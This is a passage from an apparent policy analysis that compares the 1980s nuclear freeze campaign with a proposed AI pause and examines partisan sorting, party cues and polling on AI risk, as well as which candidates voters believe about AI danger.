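Reagan's government also offered its own ways to reduce the danger. It opened talks with the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles in late 1981, when protests in Western Europe were at their height, and on long-range weapons in June 1982. In March 1983, a week after the House began debating the freeze, Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program for shooting down missiles in flight. Whether or not the freeze prompted it, voters who feared nuclear war could now choose between the freeze and a promised defense that didn't depend on trusting Moscow.

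The freeze had been a position issue, and Reagan was on the unpopular side. He said that he too wanted to prevent nuclear war and had a plan. This moved the argument toward a valence issue, where people judged which leader would better prevent war, and that suited him because he was popular.

On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Powell, whose master's thesis is about nuclear despair, describes the discussion ABC aired afterward. The host asked Secretary of State George Shultz what ordinary Americans could do, and Shultz suggested supporting the president's policies. When an audience member brought up the freeze, another asked whether everything in the film could still happen under a freeze. The answer was yes, since tens of thousands of warheads would remain in place. The astronomer Carl Sagan called a freeze an excellent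 first step.

The movement was already shrinking, and news coverage dropped off quickly after 1983. Anthony Downs would have expected this, because people in his issue-attention cycle get bored or discouraged. Meyer thinks such explanations are incomplete. He argues that people stop marching when the government seems able to manage the problem again, so concessions to a movement make it harder to sustain.

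The collapse of the arms talks complicates Meyer's argument. Soviet negotiators walked out in late 1983, when NATO began deploying new missiles in Europe, and didn't return until 1985. Reagan therefore had no negotiations to cite during the 1984 campaign, and voters who were reassured could rely only on his tone and a visit from the Soviet foreign minister. This fits a weaker version of Meyer's argument, in which a government has to look willing to deal with the danger but does not have to make progress.

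Meyer also warns that absorption can protect what protesters oppose. After a movement against nuclear testing, the United States and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963. They then tested more often than before, but underground, where fewer people objected.

### Whether the campaign changed policy

Wittner thinks the freeze was much more successful than it looked. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement that earlier presidents negotiated. In the fall of 1983, with protests spreading, he told Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, often met Western activists and followed some of their advice. By the early 1990s the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons, which is roughly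 what Forsberg had asked for.

But Gorbachev's reforms and the Soviet collapse could explain most of this without an American protest movement. Reagan may not have needed much persuading. Paul Lettow argued in a 2005 book that Reagan had for decades wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. An article in the left-wing magazine CounterPunch concluded that the campaign amounted to less than nothing, because it raised awareness of the danger but made no demands on those in power.

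Meyer takes a middle position. In *A Winter of Discontent*, his 1990 book on the freeze, he argues that the movement had a small but real influence when it pushed Reagan to call nuclear war unwinnable, and that this later led to more concrete gains. He credits the movement with restoring arms control, the normal policy before Reagan, but not with achieving a freeze. Military spending still rose and the new missiles still went to Europe. He also notes that leaders rarely admit to giving in to protesters, so their memoirs are poor evidence. Researchers instead have to infer influence from policy changes that are hard to explain otherwise. These inferences are weaker for changes that came later. Reagan's new tone in April 1982 followed the freeze resolution within weeks, but the treaties came years later, after the Soviet Union had changed leaders.

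The best evidence that the movement mattered may be that Reagan's staff feared it. McFarlane told Wittner years later that they had seen it as potentially "a serious partisan political threat that could affect the election in '84". It turned out not to be one, but Reagan's staff couldn't know that in 1982, with 10.7 million votes for the freeze and a recession under way. The White House changed its language well before the 1984 election. So a movement can get concessions because politicians think its issue might decide an election, even if it never does.

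### Comparing the freeze with an AI pause

| | Nuclear freeze | AI pause |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons | Stop developing more powerful AI, usually until someone shows that it is safe |
| Foreign rival | The Soviet Union, which would have to stop too | China; the Sanders-Casar bill would pause American development and seek agreements abroad |
| Verification | Seismometers could detect most underground tests and satellites could count missile silos; factories were harder to check | Inspectors could look for large data centers and advanced chips, but no rival countries have agreed to this |
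| Experts | Scientists and former officials on both sides | AI researchers and company heads on both sides |
| Who would have to stop | Two governments | Private companies, under government orders |
| Contact with the technology | Almost none for most people | Half of Americans had used AI to research a topic by March 2026 |

The freeze and an AI pause are both simple demands. Meyer notes that movements build around demands short enough for a placard, which let people with different aims march together. Some freeze supporters wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and others only wanted to save money. Simple demands cause problems later, when legislators have to write down the details. One amendment would have canceled the freeze after a set time, and an opponent could limit a pause in the same way by replacing "until it is safe" with "for six months".

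The presence of a foreign rival probably affects votes most. Reagan's main argument against the freeze was that it would leave America weaker than the Soviet Union, and Trump's argument against slowing AI is much the same. Forsberg answered this objection by proposing a mutual halt from the start, and every successful state measure that called for a freeze included the word "mutual" or a version of it. The Sanders-Casar bill doesn't make the American pause depend on China's agreement. A candidate who defended the bill would probably find this objection harder to answer than Mondale did.

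Verification and expert disagreement affect votes less directly, through the arguments they supply, since few people will study either. Heritage used doubts about Soviet honesty against the freeze. Freeze supporters, in turn, had an answer to the claim that they should leave the subject to specialists. Brian Coyne, who ran the campaign in Nebraska, told Jagoda that the experts had handled it for 37 years and produced 50,000 nuclear weapons. Scientists also made verification more believable. Three of them, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* how American and Soviet physicists worked together on arms control outside official channels. In 1986, a private American group placed seismometers near the main Soviet test site. Nobody has yet done the equivalent for AI in China.

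In 1984, anyone who wanted a freeze knew whom to blame, because the president commanded the arsenal and ran the negotiations. With AI, companies make the decisions, and voters can't vote them out. A president who wanted a pause would need a law or the companies' consent. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* reports that Sanders called on OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development and threatened to act in the Senate if they didn't.

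However, states have more power over companies than they had over missiles. Meyer observes that state and local officials had no direct say in nuclear policy, which is why the 1982 measures produced letters to the president. California has already regulated AI developers by law, so a state ballot measure could also bind them, unless Congress or the courts prevented it. Such a measure would also attract far more industry spending than one that only produced a letter.

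Daily contact with the technology may be the biggest difference. A freeze would have taken nothing away from most people, and New Jersey's ballot question offered them tax cuts from the savings. An AI pause would delay products that many people use. But people can also have personal grievances against AI that they could not have against a missile in a silo. In a 1982 column that Meyer quotes, Russell Baker joked that people soon lose respect for an economist whose theory puts them out of work, but that there would be little point in revising their opinion of nuclear strategists who got everyone killed. People can distrust AI companies over both personal harm and catastrophic risk, and so far personal concerns about jobs and electricity bills have moved more voters.

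### What writers on AI have concluded

How successful the freeze looks to AI campaigners depends on whether they count votes or policies. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post comparing past protests against technologies, counts policies. It estimates that protest raised the chance of Reagan's move toward a freeze by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the chance of the later treaties by 5 to 15. These are informed guesses, but the gap between them matches the timing, since Reagan changed his tone soon after the protests and the treaties came much later.

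Commenters on the post are more pessimistic about an AI pause, arguing that it has few allies among powerful politicians. The freeze had the support of Kennedy and Hatfield within two years of Forsberg's proposal, and of a House majority within about three. The post predates the Sanders-Casar bill, which has given a pause some allies in Congress, but no Republican senator has taken Hatfield's role. The commenters suggest that, for now, protests would do more to widen the range of ideas that politicians take seriously than to bring about a pause.

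Others prefer the treaties to the movement as a model. The Free Beacon article discusses a proposal by the writer Sebastian Mallaby for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, under which Washington would negotiate joint safety principles with China and other powers. Governments negotiated that treaty in the 1960s largely without a mass campaign for it, so it doesn't show how to win votes. But a similar AI treaty would give a government under pressure something to propose instead of a pause, as arms talks gave Reagan an alternative to a freeze. Trump's September accord with six AI companies, which promises outside auditors, may already serve that purpose at home, although it came before any large movement had formed to demand more.

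## How voters divide by party on a new issue

Political scientists call it partisan sorting when people's views on an issue come to line up with their party. Republican and Democratic voters once held fairly similar views on climate change, but by 2010 Democrats were more than twice as likely as Republicans to believe that global warming had begun. A nuclear freeze drew support from both parties in 1983, when about 60 House Republicans voted for it even though their own president opposed it. If voters sort on AI, those who fear a catastrophe will have a clearer choice between the parties, but campaigners will probably lose many supporters in one of them.

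### Following the party

Most people have no time to work out their own view of carbon taxes or AI audits, so they adopt the views of politicians they trust. The signals they take from these politicians are called elite cues. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains how these cues spread. People who follow politics hear more political messages than people who don't. Both groups accept most of what they hear unless they know enough about who stands for what to notice that it comes from a side they oppose. When a pollster calls, they answer from whichever accepted messages come to mind.

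If Zaller is right, attentive voters should be the first to split when politicians do. His main example was the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leaders of both parties backed the war, attentive liberals and attentive conservatives both supported it more than people who ignored politics. By 1970 prominent liberals had turned against it, and attentive liberals had followed them while attentive conservatives had not.

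Suppose 60 of 100 Democrats and 60 of 100 Republicans want to slow AI. In each party, 30 people follow politics closely, and 18 of those 30 want to slow it. Then a Republican president attacks the idea, Democratic leaders embrace it, and all the people who follow politics closely adopt their own party's view. Now 72 Democrats and 42 Republicans want to slow AI. The gap between the parties has grown from 0 to 30 points because 30 people out of 200 changed their minds. Overall support in a national poll would fall only from 60 to 57 percent.

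Voters could also sort by keeping their views and changing parties. Gabriel Lenz, in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), compared the two explanations using surveys that interviewed the same people before and after a campaign made an issue prominent. In 2000, for example, Al Gore and George W. Bush debated whether workers should invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. Lenz found that voters mostly learned their preferred candidate's position and then adopted it. Few switched candidates over the issue. They were more willing to judge politicians on performance, such as the state of the economy.

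This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a pause will win votes. If a politician opposes a pause, supporters who favor one may well change their minds about it and keep supporting the politician.

Edward Carmines and James Stimson, who argued that new issues come from the losing side, showed in their 1989 book *Issue Evolution* how far sorting can go over decades, mainly on race. In the 1950s Republicans in Congress were at least as favorable to civil rights as Democrats, whose party included the segregationist South. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, signed the Civil Rights Act, which his Republican opponent, Senator Barry Goldwater, had voted against. Members of Congress moved apart on civil rights, party activists followed, and ordinary voters began to see a difference between the parties and sort themselves by it. Sorting can therefore create the third condition in *The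 American Voter*, that voters see one party as closer to their own view.

### Climate change

*Polarization on Global Warming* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) analyzed ten years of Gallup polls. The table gives the share of each party's supporters who thought the effects of global warming had already begun.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60.4% | 49.1% | 11.3 |
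| 2004 | 57.2% | 42.5% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 69.6% | 44.9% | 24.7 |
| 2008 | 75.6% | 42.2% | 33.4 |
| 2010 | 69.7% | 29.0% | 40.7 |

Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats. Among all Americans, the share was 54 percent in 2001, 61 percent in 2008, and 50 percent in 2010. The national figures for 2001 and 2010 alone don't show most of these changes.

The gap between the parties was widest among people who said they understood global warming very well. In that group, 79 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans believed it had begun. Among people who claimed less understanding, the figures were 62 and 44 percent. A college degree was also associated with a 19-point increase in belief among Democrats and a 5-point increase among Republicans. Zaller's theory predicts this pattern, because people who follow an issue hear more of what their party's leaders say about it. Once politicians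 have taken sides on AI, even campaigns that only inform people could widen the gap.

Climate was an extreme case, but the parties divided over other environmental problems too, as Deborah Guber found in *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) when she compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. She concluded that people align with their party only as they learn where its leaders stand.

McCright and Dunlap inferred the influence of politicians from the pattern of answers, but Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, measured what politicians said. They combined nearly 200 polls into an index of climate skepticism and used software to track party cues in news coverage. Skepticism moved with these cues, and those from Democrats mattered most, even for Republican voters. An experiment with 3,000 Americans supported their explanation that Republicans were reacting against the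 other party more than following their own.

The 2008 election fits their account. John McCain, the Republican nominee, wanted to cap greenhouse gas emissions, yet Republican voters were a little more doubtful about global warming that year than the year before. Between the 2008 and 2009 polls, as Barack Obama took office promising climate legislation, the share of Republicans who believed that warming had begun fell from 42 to 32 percent. The share also fell among Democrats, from 76 to 68 percent, so party alone does not explain the decline. The recession may have contributed.

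Party cues may be weaker in daily life than in experiments. In *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, Skytte (2025) tested the kind of cues that appear in ordinary news and found that most people barely changed their policy views. Weak cues could still have produced the party gap on climate, which widened by about three points a year, if voters heard them for a decade.

### Where sorting stayed weak

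Politicians can only divide voters on subjects they talk about. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared two topics on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more likely to doubt climate change. Their views on evolution did not vary with how closely they followed the news, and probably came from religion and upbringing.

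Early AI lawmaking is a closer comparison. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support in both parties, even for binding regulation. Only about 2 percent of the legislators they emailed replied, so the debates are better evidence than the survey.

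They name four things that can set off a party fight:

- **How politicians define the problem.** AI as a threat to civil rights and AI as a contest with China appeal to different parties.
- **Which tools they propose.** A study group divides legislators less than a new regulator does.
- **Who takes part.** Legislators of both parties listened to academics, whereas civil rights groups or technology executives can put one side off.
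- **Which existing policy area the bill falls into.** A bill about police software inherits the old quarrels over policing.

AI was a vague issue, so the bills' supporters steered it toward the least controversial policy area, which Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping. The tactic became harder as lobbyists organized and legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones. A pause would be among the strictest measures, so it should be more likely than an audit rule to divide the parties.

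The agreement also had limits from the beginning. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, in which Republican officials supported regulating AI less than Democratic officials did. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys did not noticeably change this gap, which fit the parties' existing views on regulation in general.

### Party gaps on AI

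Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and that the parties were equally concerned by 2025. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now trust the government to regulate AI less than Republicans do, a full reversal of the earlier pattern. The table compares these results with two later surveys, one by Labow for AP-NORC and one by the AI Policy Institute.

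| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Anderson and Bishop) | 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| The same question | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center) | 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| The same question | February 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | 2024 | 59% | 60% |
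| The same question | February 2026 | 65% | 53% |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch (AI Policy Institute) | June 2026 | 88% | 83% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it (AI Policy Institute) | June 2026 | 84% | 83% |

The reversal on government reflects who is president as much as it reflects views on AI. The regulator would have answered to Joe Biden in 2024 and to Donald Trump in 2026. By March 2025, 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, while only 36 percent trusted the United States to do so.

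The question about companies is better evidence of sorting, because elections don't change who runs them. The parties' answers were 1 point apart in 2024 and 12 points apart in 2026. In a separate Harris Poll survey of corporate reputations, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). For Anthropic, which angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift limits on military and surveillance uses of its models, the gap was still 1 point. Opinions of AI companies may partly depend on how well each company gets on with the president.

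Personal experience with AI doesn't explain why Democrats have become warier of it. Bloom and Makridis (2026) found in *The Politics of AI* that 27.8 percent of Democrats and 22.5 percent of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025. People who use AI a lot tend to like it more, so usage alone should have made Democrats more favorable toward it than Republicans.

The near-agreement between the parties on an off switch comes from responses to statements that mention no politician or tradeoff and are worded in a way that encourages agreement. In the same survey, AI Policy Institute (2026) found that 83 percent of Republicans and 7 percent of Democrats had a favorable view of Trump. Nobody knows how Republicans would answer the off-switch question if they were told that Trump opposed one. The public record doesn't show that he does, but he has opposed slowing AI down, and the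 gap between the parties on the pace of development is 22 points.

Climate opinion had a gap of that size in 2005, but only 41 percent of Republicans then believed that warming had begun, whereas 54 percent now think AI is moving too fast. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Republican voters were more likely than Democrats to support export controls (72 percent to 61) and government national-security testing (65 percent to 56). Democrats were more likely to support government-led standards and cooperation with allies. The parties' voters seem to disagree more about how to control AI than about whether to control it.

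Views about jobs and prices could divide voters further. Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada and sorted them into four groups by what they expected AI to do to the economy. People who saw AI as a threat wanted to block job losses, while optimists preferred retraining. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that the groups already lined up with people's politics, and that the researchers think politicians could easily exploit this.

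### The parties in Congress

Newsweek rated every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), using votes and public statements. Its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy, but that on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

*I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, by a journalist at the Washington news site NOTUS, came to a very different conclusion. It sorted 256 members by their statements and bills. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15 percent of either group took the opposite view.

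Newsweek's count separated the subjects, while NOTUS gave each member one label for AI as a whole. NOTUS could label a member "positive" for supporting AI infrastructure, so its figures probably include much of the split over data centers. It also left out members who had said too little to classify, who may well have the mildest views. Most likely, the parties have different attitudes toward the industry but have not yet taken firm opposing positions on safety.

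Most members of Congress have no known position on catastrophic AI risk. *What Washington Says About AGI* used language models to find and score each member's statements on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Few members had said anything that took it seriously, and those who had were not concentrated in either party. The paper acknowledges that the scores are noisy, but misread statements are unlikely to explain such widespread silence.

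### The cues so far

Trump gave voters the strongest party cue on AI in 2025. House Republicans had tried to impose a ten-year ban on most state AI laws. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, reports that the Senate version would have denied states that passed such laws access to $500 million in federal funds. The Senate voted almost unanimously to remove the provision. In December, Republican leaders left a similar measure out of the annual defense bill, although Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Brett Guthrie supported it, according to Beecher Local's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium* (2025).

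Trump then signed an executive order that told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal money from them. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order's force depends on judges and on how much states need the money. Republicans also kept disagreeing with Trump about the order. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, 2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that the order neutered the states and clarified where the parties stood.

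Republican voters have heard these cues:

- In August 2026 Trump wrote that communities that refuse data centers would end up "backwards and poor".
- The White House told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026).
- Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's attempt to override state laws and pushed an AI "bill of rights", which failed.
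- Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has attacked the industry repeatedly.
- Trump himself has signed an order adding some oversight of AI companies, as well as his September accord with them.

Democratic voters have heard a more consistent message, though their leaders disagree too:

- Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence with Representative Greg Casar, and a moratorium on data centers with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.
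- Senator Mark Warner criticized the moratorium, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).
- Representatives Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee sit on a House Democratic commission on AI, and Lieu has urged the White House and technology companies to accept one federal standard, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.
- About a dozen Democrats moved out of the "critical" group in the NOTUS count after the journalist emailed members, and many of their staff had called the label too simple.

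Zaller's model predicts that voters will divide by party slowly when cues are this mixed, because attentive Republicans hear both sides from politicians they trust. Voters can also reject a clear cue. The president and most Republicans in Congress favor data centers, but most Republican voters still oppose having one nearby. They can see the building and the electricity bill for themselves. Nobody can check a claim about superintelligence that way, so politicians can probably change voters' views on catastrophic risk more easily.

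### What a party divide is worth

Campaigners might welcome a party divide, because it would give people who care about AI risk a reason to choose between the parties. Climate change offers the best test of how many votes that is worth. *Climate change opinion and recent presidential elections* (2024), by Matthew Burgess and colleagues, used survey data on individual voters in 2016 and 2020 to estimate how strongly climate views predicted each person's vote, after allowing for demographics and opinions on other issues. It then projected the 2020 result if voters had been indifferent between the parties' climate positions. The paper concluded that climate opinion had shifted the national margin toward Joe Biden by 3 points or more, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2024).

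Biden won the popular vote by about 4.5 points, but he carried six states by less than 3 points each, which were Georgia, Arizona, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan. A uniform 3-point shift would have given Trump all six states and the presidency. In the researchers' simulation of the Electoral College, the effect was also large enough to change the result.

A 3-point effect requires both many concerned voters and a large lead in trust. Democrats had a 26-point advantage on climate in a survey cited by Burgess and colleagues. If the voters for whom climate was decisive split by the same margin, they made up about 12 percent of the electorate. Probably well under 3 percent of voters base their choice on AI catastrophe. Even if 3 percent did and Democrats led among them by 26 points, the party would gain about 0.8 points.

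The 3-point estimate may also be too high. In the same report, 67 percent of voters rated climate change somewhat or very important, and 77 percent of those voted for Biden. Together they made up 52 percent of all voters, about Biden's entire share of the vote. If the sample matched the electorate, almost nobody who thought climate unimportant voted for him. By 2020, views on climate were so tied to party that it is hard to tell which influenced the other. Lenz's findings suggest that many Democrats cared about climate because they were Democrats. Burgess and his colleagues controlled for other opinions, but that doesn't establish whether the climate opinion or the vote came first.

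Independents provide stronger evidence because party loyalty explains less of how they vote. Biden led by 72 points among independents who called climate change very important, according to the paper, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post.

### What it costs

The first effect of a partisan divide would be a loss of support in one party. If opinion on the pace of AI moved as opinion on climate did between 2001 and 2010, the share saying AI is developing too fast would rise 9 points among Democrats, to 85 percent, and fall 20 points among Republicans, to 34 percent. The national figure would drop only about 5 points, but a Republican senator who wanted to slow AI would have the support of about a third of her party's voters instead of a majority.

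The second problem with a party split is that laws don't last. In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, without a single Republican vote. Three years later a Republican Congress ended or cut back many of its tax credits. Something similar has already happened with AI on a smaller scale. Biden signed an executive order in 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A rule that lasts four years gives little protection against a danger that could persist for decades, and companies have less reason to spend money complying with a rule they expect the next president to cancel.

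When the parties are divided on an issue, it is also hard for either one to pass laws on it alone. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Until January 2029 they also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. A Democratic Party that won votes by promising a pause could not enact one on its own before then.

### The case for working in both parties

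Even when the national parties agree, a primary can give voters a choice between candidates who disagree. This is the reasoning behind groups such as Public First, which spent money on candidates of both parties in 2026. A Republican who wants AI testing can run against a Republican who doesn't, and whoever wins, the race doesn't lead voters to see testing as a Democratic idea.

Republican voters seem open to regulating AI. Dean Ball, lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that they "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that these voters preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm. When the institute compared messages about AI, statements by Hawley and Pope Leo XIV did better than one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen.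 The institute campaigns for such rules, so it had a reason to publish these results, but the AI Policy Institute's figures for Republicans are consistent with them.

Working in both parties also has a drawback. Most people in a general election vote by party label, and they can't infer a candidate's position on AI from the label if both parties contain supporters and opponents of a pause. Campaigners would have to teach voters each candidate's position one race at a time.

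Avoiding a party divide on catastrophic risk seems worthwhile, at least for now. Because so few voters choose a candidate based on the issue, a divide would gain the party that backs action less than a point, while the loss of Republican support could make a lasting law impossible. This would change if the issue came to decide 10 percent of votes, as climate may have done, and one party were clearly ready to act.

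Campaigners don't fully control whether a new issue divides voters by party. Renae Marshall, who worked on the climate report with Burgess, said in UC Santa Barbara's *Climate concerns likely gave Democrats the White House in 2020* that some environmental issues have polarized less than others, which leaves room for coalitions. For AI to stay among the less polarized issues, prominent Republicans would have to keep saying that the danger is real, even when a Democratic president says so too. McCain supported a cap on emissions, but Republican voters still moved away from it, so one or two such politicians are unlikely to be enough.

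## Which candidates are believed about AI risk

Few voters can check a claim about superintelligence themselves, so they have to judge the person making it. They may believe a candidate about an unfamiliar danger because she has worked in the field or acted on the danger before doing so was popular. They may also believe her because her position hurts her in some way or contradicts her own side.

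Voters have more reason to believe a candidate who takes a political risk over AI, because anyone can say that AI is dangerous. Suppose 100 politicians say it and 50 of them mean it. A voter who hears one of them can't tell whether that politician is sincere. Then a bill to regulate AI comes up, and anyone who backs it will face millions of dollars of hostile advertising. If 40 of the sincere politicians back it anyway and only 10 of the others do, a voter who picks one of the 50 backers at random has an 80 percent chance of picking a sincere one.

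That shows voters only that the politician is sincere. A sincere politician can still be wrong about AI, or be right and not know what to do about it.

### Who gains from talking about an issue

Stephen Ansolabehere and Shanto Iyengar tested how much a candidate's party affects whether people believe her. During California's 1992 Senate campaign, they showed people a newscast that included stories about crime or unemployment, with a campaign advertisement in the commercial break. The advertisement's pictures and text were the same whether it endorsed the Republican or the Democrat. According to Wikisum's *Ansolabehere and Iyengar*, a graduate student's notes on their 1994 article, Republicans gained from advertisements about crime but not unemployment, and Democrats the reverse. It made no difference whether the newscast had covered the same issue.

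A second experiment focused on sexual harassment, a year after Anita Hill accused a Supreme Court nominee of it. This time all the candidates were Democrats. Dianne Feinstein and Barbara Boxer, who were running for the Senate, gained more from the issue than Bill Clinton did. Party reputation can't explain that difference, so voters must have been judging the candidates themselves. This is encouraging for a candidate who wants voters to trust her on AI, because neither party has much of a reputation on that issue.

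Candidates have more trouble being believed on issues where voters trust the other party more. In 1988 George H. W. Bush promised to be the "education president", although voters had long trusted Democrats more on schools. In *Wanted*, Norpoth and Buchanan (1992) used a Harris survey to study this kind of appeal, which they call trespassing. They concluded that it mostly failed because voters relied on what they already believed about the parties.

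AI is closer to an issue that nobody owns. A Belgian experiment tested one such issue, defense, on which no party had a strong record. Walgrave, Lefevere and Nuytemans (2009), in *Issue Ownership Stability and Change*, persuaded the leaders of five Flemish parties to record 30-second statements on defense and five other subjects before the 2007 election. They edited the statements into a real evening newscast, with the real anchor introducing them, and showed it to 4,920 people online. Before and after watching, people rated each party's competence on the issue from 0 to 10. The last column subtracts the change in a control group that watched the same newscast without the statements.

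| What viewers saw | Change in the speaker's party's score | Change in the control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leader on an issue no party owned | +0.33 | −0.02 | +0.35 |
| One leader on an issue another party owned | +0.27 | +0.05 | +0.22 |
| One leader on an issue his or her own party owned | −0.05 | −0.37 | +0.32 |
| Two leaders on an issue no party owned | +0.34 | −0.08 | +0.42 |
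| Two leaders on an issue another party owned | +0.18 | −0.16 | +0.34 |

Walgrave and colleagues concluded that parties gain most on unowned issues, and the first column supports that conclusion. The last column is less clear, because parties that spoke about their own issues avoided a fall of about the same size. The control groups had only about 300 people each, so small differences between the rows may not mean much.

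The fourth row is the most relevant to AI. When two leaders spoke about defense in the same news item, both parties gained. A candidate who talks about AI risk may therefore raise her own standing on it even if her rival does the same, though she won't gain an advantage over him. The gain was only about a third of a point out of ten, measured in the same questionnaire in which people saw the clip.

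Party reputations now affect fewer American voters than they did in 1992. In *The Limits of Issue Ownership in a Polarized Era*, Wright, Clifford and Simas (2022) reminded people which issues each party is known for handling well, then asked how they would vote. The reminder changed the voting intentions of pure independents, who lean toward neither party, but not of partisans.

### Speaking against one's own side

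The best evidence on messengers who take unexpected positions comes from research on climate change. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, gave people articles containing false information about the climate. Different groups then read a correction from a Republican, a Democrat or a scientist. Corrections by Republicans speaking against their party's interest worked best. According to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, this was true regardless of the reader's party.

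In a later article, Benegal and Scruggs suggested that this is because few Republicans take this position, so it attracts attention, and because taking it can hurt them politically. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change. He had also voted for the 2008 bank bailout, which angered many of the same voters, so his climate position may not have been why he lost. But politicians who have watched a colleague lose like that will hesitate to speak out, so the most persuasive messengers tend to stay quiet or leave office.

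People who never face a primary can deliver the message more safely. The Journalist's Resource describes a field experiment in which researchers showed online videos to voters in two competitive congressional districts for a month. The speakers were people Republicans tend to trust, such as evangelicals and retired military personnel. Republicans in particular became more likely to accept that global warming is real and could harm future generations. Like the correction experiment, this one measured beliefs about the climate, so neither shows that a Republican who says such things wins more votes.

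On AI, it is less obvious who would be speaking against their own side. A Republican who wants to keep AI under human control would not be, since most Republican voters want that too. A Republican who calls for a pause contradicts Trump, so she takes a political risk and should be more believable. A former AI engineer of any party who supports regulation should also be more believable, because he is speaking against his own industry.

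Scientific expertise alone may be less persuasive. In the climate experiment, scientists persuaded people less than Republicans did. In the informal test of eleven arguments about AI risk, the argument from expert opinion came last.

### What voters say they would do

In a January 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, 76 percent of voters, including 71 percent of Republicans, said they would prefer a candidate in their district who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large, according to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). No candidate had then run a major race on the issue and no AI super PAC existed, so voters had little to go on.

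The result overstates how many votes the position is worth. The question described the candidate by a single position and gave a reason to like it. It didn't mention a party, and a Republican who prefers a pro-regulation candidate in a poll may find that the actual candidate is a Democrat. Respondents also knew where the candidate stood, which many voters in a real election never find out.

Suppose AI decides the votes of 2 percent of the electorate, who would otherwise split evenly. If 76 percent of them choose the candidate who supports regulation, her lead grows by 0.02 × (0.76 − 0.24), or about 1 percentage point. Taken literally, the poll would imply a lead of 52 points.

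In 2026 the AI Policy Institute polled 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races. In both surveys, 81 percent wanted guardrails on AI. The published summary covers views on policy but not which candidate people would vote for.

A conjoint experiment that varied a candidate's position on AI would be more informative, but few, if any, have been published. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the method to regulations instead of candidates. Respondents made nine choices between hypothetical rules, which differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they were national or international.

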